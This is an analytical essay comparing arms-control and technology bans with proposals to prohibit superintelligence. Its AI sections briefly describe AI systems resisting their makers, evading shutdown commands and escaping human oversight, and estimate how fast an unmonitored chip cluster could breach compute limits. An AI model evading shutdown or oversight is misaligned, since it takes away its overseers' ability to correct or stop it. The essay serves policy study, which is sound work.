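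India lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri then approved early work on a nuclear explosive, years before the NPT opened for signature, so the programme did not begin as a protest against the treaty. India has always objected to the NPT's division of states into two ranks, and it is the best example for those who blame inequality for the spread of nuclear weapons. Resentment and a desire for status probably made it easier for later governments to continue the programme.

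North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, secretly extracted plutonium, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It had lost its Soviet protector and feared an American attack. In October 2016, weeks after its fifth test, it voted in favour of negotiating the nuclear ban treaty. The prospect of a treaty with the same rules for every state evidently did not make it feel safe enough to stop its weapons programme.

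Iran began buying enrichment technology in the 1980s, during a war in which Iraq attacked it with poison gas. American intelligence agencies later judged that it had stopped organised work on a weapon in 2003, the year an American invasion removed Saddam Hussein. Iran often complains of double standards, particularly over Israel, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT. That complaint is about whom powerful states choose to punish, and a ban that Israel and the United States reject would do little to answer it. Despite its grievances, Iran had not tested a nuclear weapon when the United States and Israel attacked it.

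Security is partly tied to inequality, since a country that fears the United States also fears American nuclear weapons. Some of the threats such a country faces would shrink if every holder disarmed, but a ban that the holders refuse leaves those threats in place.

Inequality does cause harm, but mostly in other parts of the regime. Müller and Wunderlich (2020), in *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, observe that double standards can provoke "resentment and rebellion" against a norm. States without nuclear weapons often refuse new non-proliferation duties until the holders meet their own. Brazil, for example, has declined the International Atomic Energy Agency's stronger inspections, citing the lack of progress on disarmament. Weaker inspections make it easier for some other country to hide a bomb programme, so inequality may indirectly help proliferation.

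Kaplow (2014) studied violations of the non-proliferation regime and found strong support for the idea that the regime's track record influences compliance. If he is right, letting one violator succeed may encourage others more than the treaty's unequal treatment of nuclear and non-nuclear states does. This would favour a two-tier agreement as long as the holders enforce it.

The existing nuclear powers may be getting worse at preventing proliferation. Bell and colleagues (2023) argue that the factors behind America's past success are declining, and that it will have to "pay more" for future deals. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation that the nonproliferation regime was built on. Without this cooperation, a two-tier agreement would still leave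 the existing holders armed but would do less to stop other states from acquiring the weapons.

### Why South Africa and Ukraine gave up their weapons

South Africa built its bombs while Cuban troops were fighting in Angola and much of the world was shunning it over apartheid. By the time F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, Cuba had agreed to withdraw, Namibia was on its way to independence and the Soviet threat was fading. De Klerk also planned to negotiate an end to white rule, and some officials did not want a future black-led government to inherit the bombs. He had them dismantled, and the country joined the NPT in 1991.

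Norms made disarmament more attractive to South Africa because joining the NPT offered a recognised way back into normal diplomacy, with inspectors who could confirm that the bombs were gone. American pressure had also helped to keep the arsenal secret, as the historian Hal Brands notes in Maddux's forum, so de Klerk did not have to give up a public source of national pride. But the same norms had existed throughout the 1980s without persuading his predecessors to disarm. They seem to have influenced how South Africa disarmed, and perhaps how quickly, more than whether it needed the bombs.

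Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, although Russia kept the codes needed to launch them. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 had begun to turn many Ukrainians against nuclear technology, and in 1990 Ukraine's parliament declared that the country would not have nuclear weapons. After independence, some politicians wanted to keep the warheads, or at least to get good compensation for giving them up.

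Ukraine could not join the NPT as a recognised holder of nuclear weapons, so keeping the weapons would have isolated a new state that badly needed recognition and money. In 1994 it agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, financial help and security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. American Affairs says more bluntly that the United States "blocked" Ukraine from obtaining working nuclear weapons. Both accounts fit the record, since the NPT norm defined Ukraine's options and the recognised holders made giving up the weapons much more attractive than keeping them.

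A universal ban might have given Ukraine the same moral reason to disarm, but the money, fuel and assurances came from states with nuclear weapons, which is good evidence for working with the holders. Russia then broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022. This is evidence against relying on the holders, and other governments can now doubt any assurance that a holder offers in exchange for restraint.

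### Limiting spread first and eliminating later

Governments can limit the spread of a dangerous technology first and end possession later, if the first agreement makes the second easier to reach. A Carnegie Endowment (2017) report argues that the few states with nuclear weapons must eventually respect the others' desire for equity and eliminate the weapons, or nearly 200 states will lose their motivation to preserve the order. Holders can therefore ask other states to wait, but they need to give something in return before those states lose patience.

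The NPT was weak on this point because it set no deadline for disarmament and became permanent in 1995. Müller and Wunderlich recount that in 2005 the Bush administration refused to honour earlier disarmament commitments, arguing that a previous government had made them. They call this the "death knell" for step-by-step disarmament within the NPT, because nobody can build on a step that the next president may cancel. They propose that states jointly pledge that only a later review conference, not a single government, can revoke what an earlier conference agreed.

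The Chemical Weapons Convention followed a better sequence. It let states join while they still had chemical weapons, but set a deadline for destroying them and sent inspectors to watch the destruction. Chemical weapons were easier to give up, however, because the main holders no longer depended on them for defence.

For nuclear weapons, the holders would also have to believe they could disarm without falling behind one another. Müller and Wunderlich find that disarmament has succeeded when relations between the superpowers were good and stalled when they were bad. They do not think governments should simply wait for better relations, because past agreements also helped to improve them. They suggest starting with measures that both supporters and opponents of deterrence can accept, such as taking weapons off high alert, opening hotlines and bringing the nuclear test ban into force.

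A new two-tier agreement could avoid some of the NPT's mistakes. It could state that it gives nobody a right to possess the weapon, limit what the holders may build, and expire unless all the parties renew it. The holders would give up little by accepting the statement about rights. The building limits and the expiry date would give them a reason to keep negotiating, but they might refuse to sign because of those terms.

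## Has a technology ever been ruled out before anyone had it?

Governments and scientists have ruled out several technologies before anyone had a finished version, and most of those bans have held so far. The ban that came closest to being too late was in 1995, when states prohibited blinding laser weapons that several armies were already developing. But many of the banned technologies were of little use to the people who gave them up, so these successes are weak evidence that similar bans would work for technologies people badly want.

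An early ban avoids the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, because no state has to disarm while its rival is still armed. Nobody has built factories or written war plans around the technology, so there is no owner to shame or compensate. Governments also don't yet know who would gain most from it, which makes equal rules easier to accept.

But supporters of an early ban have no victims to point to either. They have only forecasts, whereas the landmine campaign had evidence from surgeons. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to control before people understand its effects, and by the time they do, it is hard to change.

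### Blinding lasers

Sweden proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Little happened until September 1995, when governments met in Vienna to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). By then the Chinese company Norinco was marketing the ZM-87, a tripod-mounted laser. The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns* reports that its makers designed it to damage eyes permanently at two to three miles.

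The United States was at a similar stage. Human Rights Watch found that the US military had sent two laser systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War without using them, and later identified six more laser weapon programmes in American military laboratories. American military lawyers had concluded that deliberately blinding soldiers was legal, and the government was one of the main opponents of a ban until it reversed its position shortly before the conference.

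A laser weapon may already have blinded someone. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) relays a Red Cross account of an American soldier in the Gulf War who was looking through a rangefinder when a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded him. The flash could have come from an ordinary military laser rangefinder, which can also injure an eye, so the account does not prove that Iraq had a purpose-built weapon.

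Governments adopted the ban on 13 October 1995 (Doswald-Beck 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), it covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether or not they have other combat functions. States may not use these weapons or transfer them to anyone, but the protocol does not forbid developing or keeping them. It also does not cover blindness caused incidentally by lawful uses of lasers, such as guiding bombs.

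The ICRC had wanted broader wording, but the narrow definition let armies keep the lasers they relied on. Human Rights Watch lists protecting legitimate technology among the concerns that helped persuade governments to agree.

The same conference was also meant to tighten the rules on landmines, but SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that it completed only the work on lasers. Under the same consensus rule, the same governments could agree on rules for a weapon that nobody depended on but not for one that most armies stocked. Comparisons this close are rare in diplomacy, although mines were also a more complicated subject.

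The protocol took effect in July 1998. In a statement in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, the ICRC said that states had outlawed a weapon before its deployment on the battlefield for the first time since 1868, when they banned exploding bullets. By then the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding laser programmes, according to Human Rights Watch's *HRW questions US laser programs* (1998). The group still worried about dazzlers, lasers meant to impair sight temporarily, because the line between dazzling and blinding was unclear. Dazzlers have since become common, but no government openly equips its soldiers with lasers meant to blind people permanently.

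### Weather, orbit and the seabed

From 1967 to 1972 the United States seeded clouds from aircraft over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to try to lengthen the monsoon and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. After journalists exposed the operation, the US Senate called for a ban on such methods, and the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical draft treaties.

The resulting convention of 1977 forbids its parties from using environmental modification against one another if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. Their examples of possible effects included earthquakes, tidal waves and changes to the weather. Nobody could start an earthquake on demand then, and nobody can now, so governments have had little opportunity to break the ban. Cloud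 seeding, the only technique a government had used in war, may often fall below the threshold.

Nuclear weapons in orbit were a more realistic prospect. The United States exploded a nuclear device about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962, and both superpowers had rockets that could have put a bomb in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space. The superpowers gave up little by agreeing, because a bomb in orbit is hard to maintain and passes over its target only at certain times, and they already had missiles on land and in submarines.

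The Soviet Union then worked around the treaty's wording. From 1969 it deployed a missile whose warhead would enter orbit but come down before completing a circuit, and the United States decided that testing it did not break the treaty. The treaty also gives no one the right to inspect satellites before launch. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied this, but two months later vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. There is no public evidence that any state has put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

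The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids states from fixing nuclear weapons to the ocean floor more than twelve nautical miles from the coast. It does not restrict submarines, which can move and hide, so few navies would have preferred a launcher fixed to the seabed. In both treaties, governments that already had the bomb agreed not to put it in certain places, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a capability.

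### Human cloning

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Governments reacted quickly because the same method might one day produce a child, and the Council of Europe opened a binding ban on human cloning for signature in January 1998.

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning, meaning cloning to produce a baby. Almost every government agreed. But the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to also ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain, Belgium and China allowed. Neither side would accept the other's version, and the UN gave up on a treaty. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity", by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.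 Britain voted against it, although cloning a baby had been a crime there since 2001.

Without the broader definition, supporters could probably have had a treaty. The lack of one does not seem to have affected what scientists did, since dozens of countries passed their own bans and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement claimed to have produced one in 2002 but never let independent scientists test the claim.

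The technology has meanwhile come closer. An American team made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, counts human cloning among existing red lines, though he doubts that prohibition alone often stops a technology from spreading. There were other strong reasons not to clone humans, since cloned animals often died young or had serious abnormalities, and infertile couples had safer ways to have children.

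### Editing the genes of future children

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that any resulting child can pass on. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, introduced in 2012, made this much easier. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to go ahead with it before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus. Many European countries already had bans, and the US Congress stopped the country's drug regulator from considering any trials.

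In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had simple ways to protect a baby from a father's infection. A third child with edited genes was born later. His university dismissed him, more than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the work, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

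Scientists had forbidden editing only for the time being. A 2017 report by the American national academies had concluded that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases under strict oversight, and He cited it in support of his project. A conditional norm like this lets each researcher decide that the conditions have been met. Professional disapproval could ruin He's career afterwards, but it did not stop him. Several foreign scientists had heard about his plans from him, and none raised a public alarm.

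The reaction seems to have deterred others, since no one has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo. But commercial interest is growing. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to research heritable editing, while three industry and scientific bodies called for a ten-year moratorium. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually have their embryos screened instead, which reduces the medical demand for editing. A larger market could develop for adding traits that neither parent has, which screening cannot do.

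### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, and life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one version of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite versions throughout. In December 2024, a group of scientists warned against creating one in the journal *Science* and in a 299-page technical report. Several of them had hoped to make mirror organisms but changed their minds after studying the danger, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

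Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that normally limit bacterial populations might be unable to attack it. It would find less to eat, but the scientists concluded that one robust enough could still survive and spread if it escaped from a laboratory. They estimated that making one was at least a decade away and would need large investment.

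These arguments are theoretical, because nobody has a mirror bacterium to study. Kz24 News reports that British scientific advisers say the reversed structure could also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. This uncertainty does not strengthen the case for building one, because the most direct way to resolve it would be to create the organism that might be dangerous.

By July 2026, disapproval of mirror life was broad. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that "pretty much everyone agrees", but adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists are pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. According to Kz24 News, the American research organisation RAND proposed a strategy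 in July to ensure that nobody creates mirror life, and specialists discussed the problem at a conference in Singapore in September.

No treaty specifically bans mirror life. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid a state from making mirror bacteria as a weapon, but it allows peaceful research. The proposals therefore include screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and limiting work aimed at a mirror organism. Chemists could still make single mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The steps in between are harder to decide on. For example, a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would help drug makers but would also bring a mirror cell closer.

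### Autonomous weapons: negotiating while use spreads

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Campaigners wanted to ban these weapons early, as had been done with blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the CCW's members agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject. They have now talked for more than twelve years, and the chance for an early ban has largely gone.

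The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026) describes these weapons as already "a reality" and spreading fast, and cites the blinding laser protocol as evidence that acting early works. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says that widespread deployment has not happened, although activists report some attacks by drones acting independently. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a person approved a particular strike.

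Governments disagree about what to forbid. The ICRC would prohibit only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and would limit the targets, places and times for which armies could use the rest. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a report on possible elements of an agreement, according to a United Nations transcript. The report did not settle whether the agreement would be legally binding.

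The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW then met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. About 100 states supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Under the consensus rule, a single objection was enough to block the proposal.

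The conference agreed to spend two more years, until 2028, developing an agreement. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the others dropped it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, noting that 163 states in a UN committee had called for negotiations the month before.

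Supporters could follow the landmine campaign's example and write a treaty outside the CCW without the states that object. That would set a standard, but the leading developers would probably stay out. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes Amnesty International's warning that autonomous weapons could become "entrenched in military practice" before any rules exist. If that happens, campaigners will have to persuade armies to give up something they already use, which is the problem an early ban was supposed to avoid.

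### Which conditions recur

Five conditions appear repeatedly in these cases, although none appears in all of them.

| Case | Narrow definition | Good substitutes | Little commercial demand | Professional disapproval | Detectable violations | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Use, but not stocks | Largely held |
| Environmental warfare | Partly | Yes | Yes | Some | Effects, but not always their cause | Held, barely tested |
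| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minor factor | Launches, but not payloads | Apparently held |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minor factor | Partly | Apparently held |
| Human cloning | In national laws, not at the UN | Yes, for most couples | Yes | Strong | Only if a birth becomes known | No confirmed birth |
| Heritable genome editing | Yes | Yes, for most diseases | Less so since 2025 | Strong but conditional | Only if a birth becomes known | Broken in 2018 |
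| Mirror bacteria | Yes for the organism, not for earlier steps | Yes, for drug molecules | Yes | Strong | Partly, through orders for materials | Too early to judge |
| Autonomous weapons | Disputed | Partly | No | Divided | Rarely | No ban, use spreading |

Substitutes and weak demand seem to matter most in ruling out a technology before anyone has it. Armies could still disable enemy soldiers without blinding them, and missiles made orbiting bombs unnecessary. Remotely piloted drones can't fully replace autonomous weapons, which can keep choosing targets when jamming would cut a pilot's link. Manufacturers can also sell much of the same technology for navigation and surveillance.

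A narrow definition helps governments agree, but it leaves similar weapons lawful, such as dazzling lasers and the Soviet missile that never completed an orbit. Professional disapproval matters most where only a few trained people have the necessary skills. Scientists can refuse to publish or fund a colleague's cloning experiment, but engineers at an arms company have less power over what their government orders.

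None of these bans created a permanent inspectorate like the one for chemical weapons, even though most violations would have been easy to hide at first. Governments probably accepted this because a rival who cheated would have gained little. They would have much stronger reasons to demand inspections for a technology that gave its first owner a large advantage.

### The technologies nobody much wanted

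Successful early bans are a biased sample. Governments are more willing to ban a technology they do not expect to need, and a ban on a useless technology will look successful whether or not it has any effect. For example, the convention on environmental modification has a nearly perfect record, but physical limits on what such techniques can do may explain this more than the treaty does.

A fairer test includes early bans on things that turned out to be useful. At the Hague conference of 1899, governments banned dropping explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature". The American delegate William Crozier persuaded them to limit the ban to five years, arguing that balloons were too inaccurate to be useful then but might improve. When governments renewed the ban in 1907, France, Germany, Italy and Russia did not sign, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs from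 an aeroplane on Ottoman forces in Libya. The 1899 ban on gas shells also failed once Germany saw a use for gas in 1915.

Blinding lasers are the best evidence on the other side, because the Pentagon was developing them and had a legal opinion in favour of using them, yet the ban changed what it built. But the Pentagon could give up those lasers without expecting to lose a war. No early ban described here has yet held against a government that expected to lose a war without the banned weapon.

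## What would be declared illegitimate in the case of frontier AI?

Most proposals to ban advanced AI would forbid governments and companies from building superintelligence or taking certain steps towards it, but would leave today's systems largely in use. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress in September 2026 that would also make it an offence to possess certain systems. Based on the sponsors' description of current AI, companies may already have some of these systems. The proposals differ most over which steps to forbid, because nobody knows exactly how a developer would build superintelligence.

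### Why AI is harder to define than a weapon

Unlike a landmine, a frontier AI system has many uses, such as writing software, summarising contracts or looking for ways into a computer network. Chlorine also has more than one use, since it disinfects drinking water and killed soldiers at Ypres. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans such chemicals except for permitted purposes. A test of purpose works less well for AI if the main danger is loss of control, where a system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop it. A laboratory trying to cure cancer could lose control of its system just as a weapons laboratory could.

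Private companies build and hold most frontier AI, whereas governments hold nuclear weapons. A treaty binds states, so each member would have to pass laws to bind the companies on its territory. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention already do this with chemical manufacturers, so private ownership is a complication but not a fundamental obstacle.

Copying is a more serious problem. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can duplicate it. Inspectors could watch the destruction of declared chemical weapons, but they could never be sure that no copy of a model remained. Some developers publish their weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1 and OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120B. A ban on possessing such models would make everyone who kept a downloaded copy an offender.

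A nuclear bomb stays in its bunker until somebody decides to use it. If the fear of losing control is justified, a superintelligence could become dangerous while its developers were still training or testing it, so there might be no safe period of possession before use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) adds a practical reason to act early. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control inference (running a trained model) as well as training, which would require much more intrusive checks.

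Even the word "superintelligence" has become confusing. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that American government documents would from then on say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Officials may now refer to ordinary AI, such as a spam filter, by almost the same term that the bill's sponsors use for a machine that could overthrow the government.

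### How far the nuclear comparison holds

States keep nuclear weapons mainly to deter attack. An uncontrollable superintelligence would be useless for that because it would threaten its owner as well as the enemy. A government that believed this would not want one even if its rival was building one, but a government that expected to keep control might see superintelligence as a decisive advantage. Nuclear-armed states already agree about what the bomb does, even though they disagree about who should have it. Before governments could declare superintelligence illegitimate, they would have to agree on what it would do to whoever built it.

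Controlling the supplies for AI also gets harder over time. A nuclear weapon still needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as it did in 1945, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ basic arithmetic operations to train today would take about 10²² in a little over four years. A fixed limit on training computation would therefore gradually stop restricting anything important.

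The comparison with nuclear weapons still holds in other respects. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors could account for the chips much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. Each government would also want proof that the others had no secret project, a problem the Baruch Plan's negotiators faced in 1946.

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose researchers argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They draw selectively on the nuclear precedents. A version of their agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 MIRI book. It cites the NPT as a model for keeping peaceful uses available and for settling inspection details outside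 the main treaty. It also points out that the IAEA was founded more than a decade before the NPT, whereas an AI treaty would have to create its own inspectorate.

The annotations also treat the NPT's record as a warning, because four states have built nuclear weapons outside it. The world has survived nine nuclear-armed states, but the draft compares a single superintelligence outside the treaty to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". If that comparison is right, an AI agreement could not tolerate a few holdouts as the NPT has. Mirror bacteria are a closer comparison than bombs in that respect, since a single organism escaping from a laboratory could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

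### Five possible targets

Campaigners who want to make something about AI unacceptable have at least five candidates.

Governments could condemn every frontier system, but if they removed the strongest models, the next strongest would become the frontier. A fixed limit would solve this problem. Governments would still have to turn people against tools that many of them use at work, which would be harder than turning them against landmines.

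Superintelligence is an easier target for a ban because no company has shown that it has one. Every government could accept the same ban without giving anything up, as with the early bans on weapons in orbit and blinding lasers. But nobody can recognise a superintelligence in advance. Developers test models after at least some training, which could be too late for a system that might resist its makers.

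Automated AI research, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, comes earlier and is easier to observe. But some developers already practise it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR estimated in November that the AI company Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A ban would therefore need to distinguish a tool that speeds up a researcher's work from a system that runs the research, and developers move gradually from one to the other.

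Governments could instead condemn only secret or unsupervised projects. A company could then build what it liked as long as outsiders could monitor the work, much as a state without nuclear weapons can enrich uranium under IAEA safeguards. Existing developers would find this the easiest rule to accept. It would also make supervised development more respectable, which people who oppose the development itself would see as a drawback.

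The last candidate is the race, in which companies and governments hurry because they expect others to. Many people on both sides of the debate dislike it, but it is hard to write into a treaty because inspectors cannot measure motives the way they can count chips, and every competitor can say that it is only keeping up.

### What counts as superintelligence?

The earliest proposals set the limit at an existing model or an amount of computing, so they did not depend on a definition. In March 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Later that year, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It would have banned AI development above an agreed amount of computing and committed its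 parties to avoid an arms race.

The statement of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, shifted attention to what its signatories feared. They called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met, as quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026). A short statement can leave "superintelligence" undefined, but a criminal law must define it, and the three longer texts do so differently.

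MIRI's annotated draft defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that description. Under the draft, if a developer exceeds the agreed limits without authorisation, the other parties therefore presume that it aimed to create superintelligence. Inspectors would only need to show that the developer had exceeded a limit.

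The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament, defines the AI it covers by its power. The draft by ControlAI, the campaign group that wrote the legislation, is also titled *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. It covers any AI that can seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the same test from the bill introduced in Parliament.

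This definition does not mention intelligence. A system that could take over military networks might qualify even if it was worse than most people at mathematics. That suits a law about danger, but "circumvent" is broad enough that a prosecutor might apply it to a specialised hacking tool that nobody would call superintelligent. Sobel promoted an earlier, narrower amendment. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and also upend international stability.

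Sanders and Casar combine both ideas in their definition, which Common Dreams quotes as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Their summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Dropping "match" removed AI that only equals people from the first part of the definition, though such AI could still fall under the second part or under the bill's separate rules on earlier stages.

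### Where would the forbidden steps begin?

All three texts ban steps towards superintelligence, because a ban on the finished system alone might come too late. In Article I of MIRI's annotated draft, each party agrees not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Because nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence, parties also must not engage in or permit activities that "materially advance" towards it.

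The rest of the draft translates this into numerical limits. It prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model to improve or adapt it, is capped at 10²³ operations. Developers must submit their training code in advance, and they may go ahead if the new international agency neither replies nor asks for more time within 30 days. The agency's Executive Council can vote by a two-thirds majority to allow larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars or medicine.

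The main limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B would both have been illegal. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. They acknowledge that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and say they chose a cautious figure. Like the NPT's cutoff date, the limit is somewhat arbitrary but gives inspectors a clear rule.

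Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By a rough calculation, this rule would guard the training limit of 10²⁴ operations much better than the post-training limit of 10²³. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed would need about four years to reach the first limit, so a cheat could not quickly train a forbidden model from scratch on an unmonitored cluster. But they would reach the second in about five months.

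The MIRI agreement would also restrict research, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current models, reduced the computing needed about sevenfold. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to check through interviews and whistleblowers. The League of Nations' advisers had dismissed a ban on laboratory research into poison gas. An idea for training AI is even harder to contain, since a researcher can explain it in an email.

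ControlAI's draft has no fixed computing limit. It requires the home secretary to monitor the supply of computing power and to regulate four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Working on automated AI research would be a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

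A developer that did not want to build superintelligence could also commit an offence by acting with "reckless disregard" for the risk. If its work materially improved a precursor skill, the court would presume that the risk was substantial. A developer that intentionally worked towards superintelligence could not defend itself by saying that it meant to produce benefits or had followed a voluntary code of practice. The drafters evidently ruled out these defences because they took the fear of losing control seriously, and good intentions would not make such a system safer.

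The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the American bill would stop the training, modification and fine-tuning of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's limit. The bill would also forbid any system that shows one of six "precursor" characteristics. Examples in HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

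### Is possession itself forbidden?

Article I of MIRI's agreement prohibits developing and deploying superintelligence but does not mention possessing it. This gap is small, since normally nobody could possess a superintelligence unless someone had first built it. The agreement deliberately allows people to go on using existing models, so companies that already had the best ones could keep running them. It does forbid people to hold a large set of AI chips outside a monitored facility. Countries that refused to join would lose all access to such chips.

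ControlAI's draft also does not make possession an offence. It bans deploying or operating a superintelligent system, and after a conviction the court must order the forfeiture and destruction of the models, data and hardware involved, including any backup.

The Sanders–Casar bill is the clear exception. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of the six traits, even inside a company. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. In announcing the bill, the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. By the sponsors' account, frontier companies may already hold systems that the bill would outlaw.

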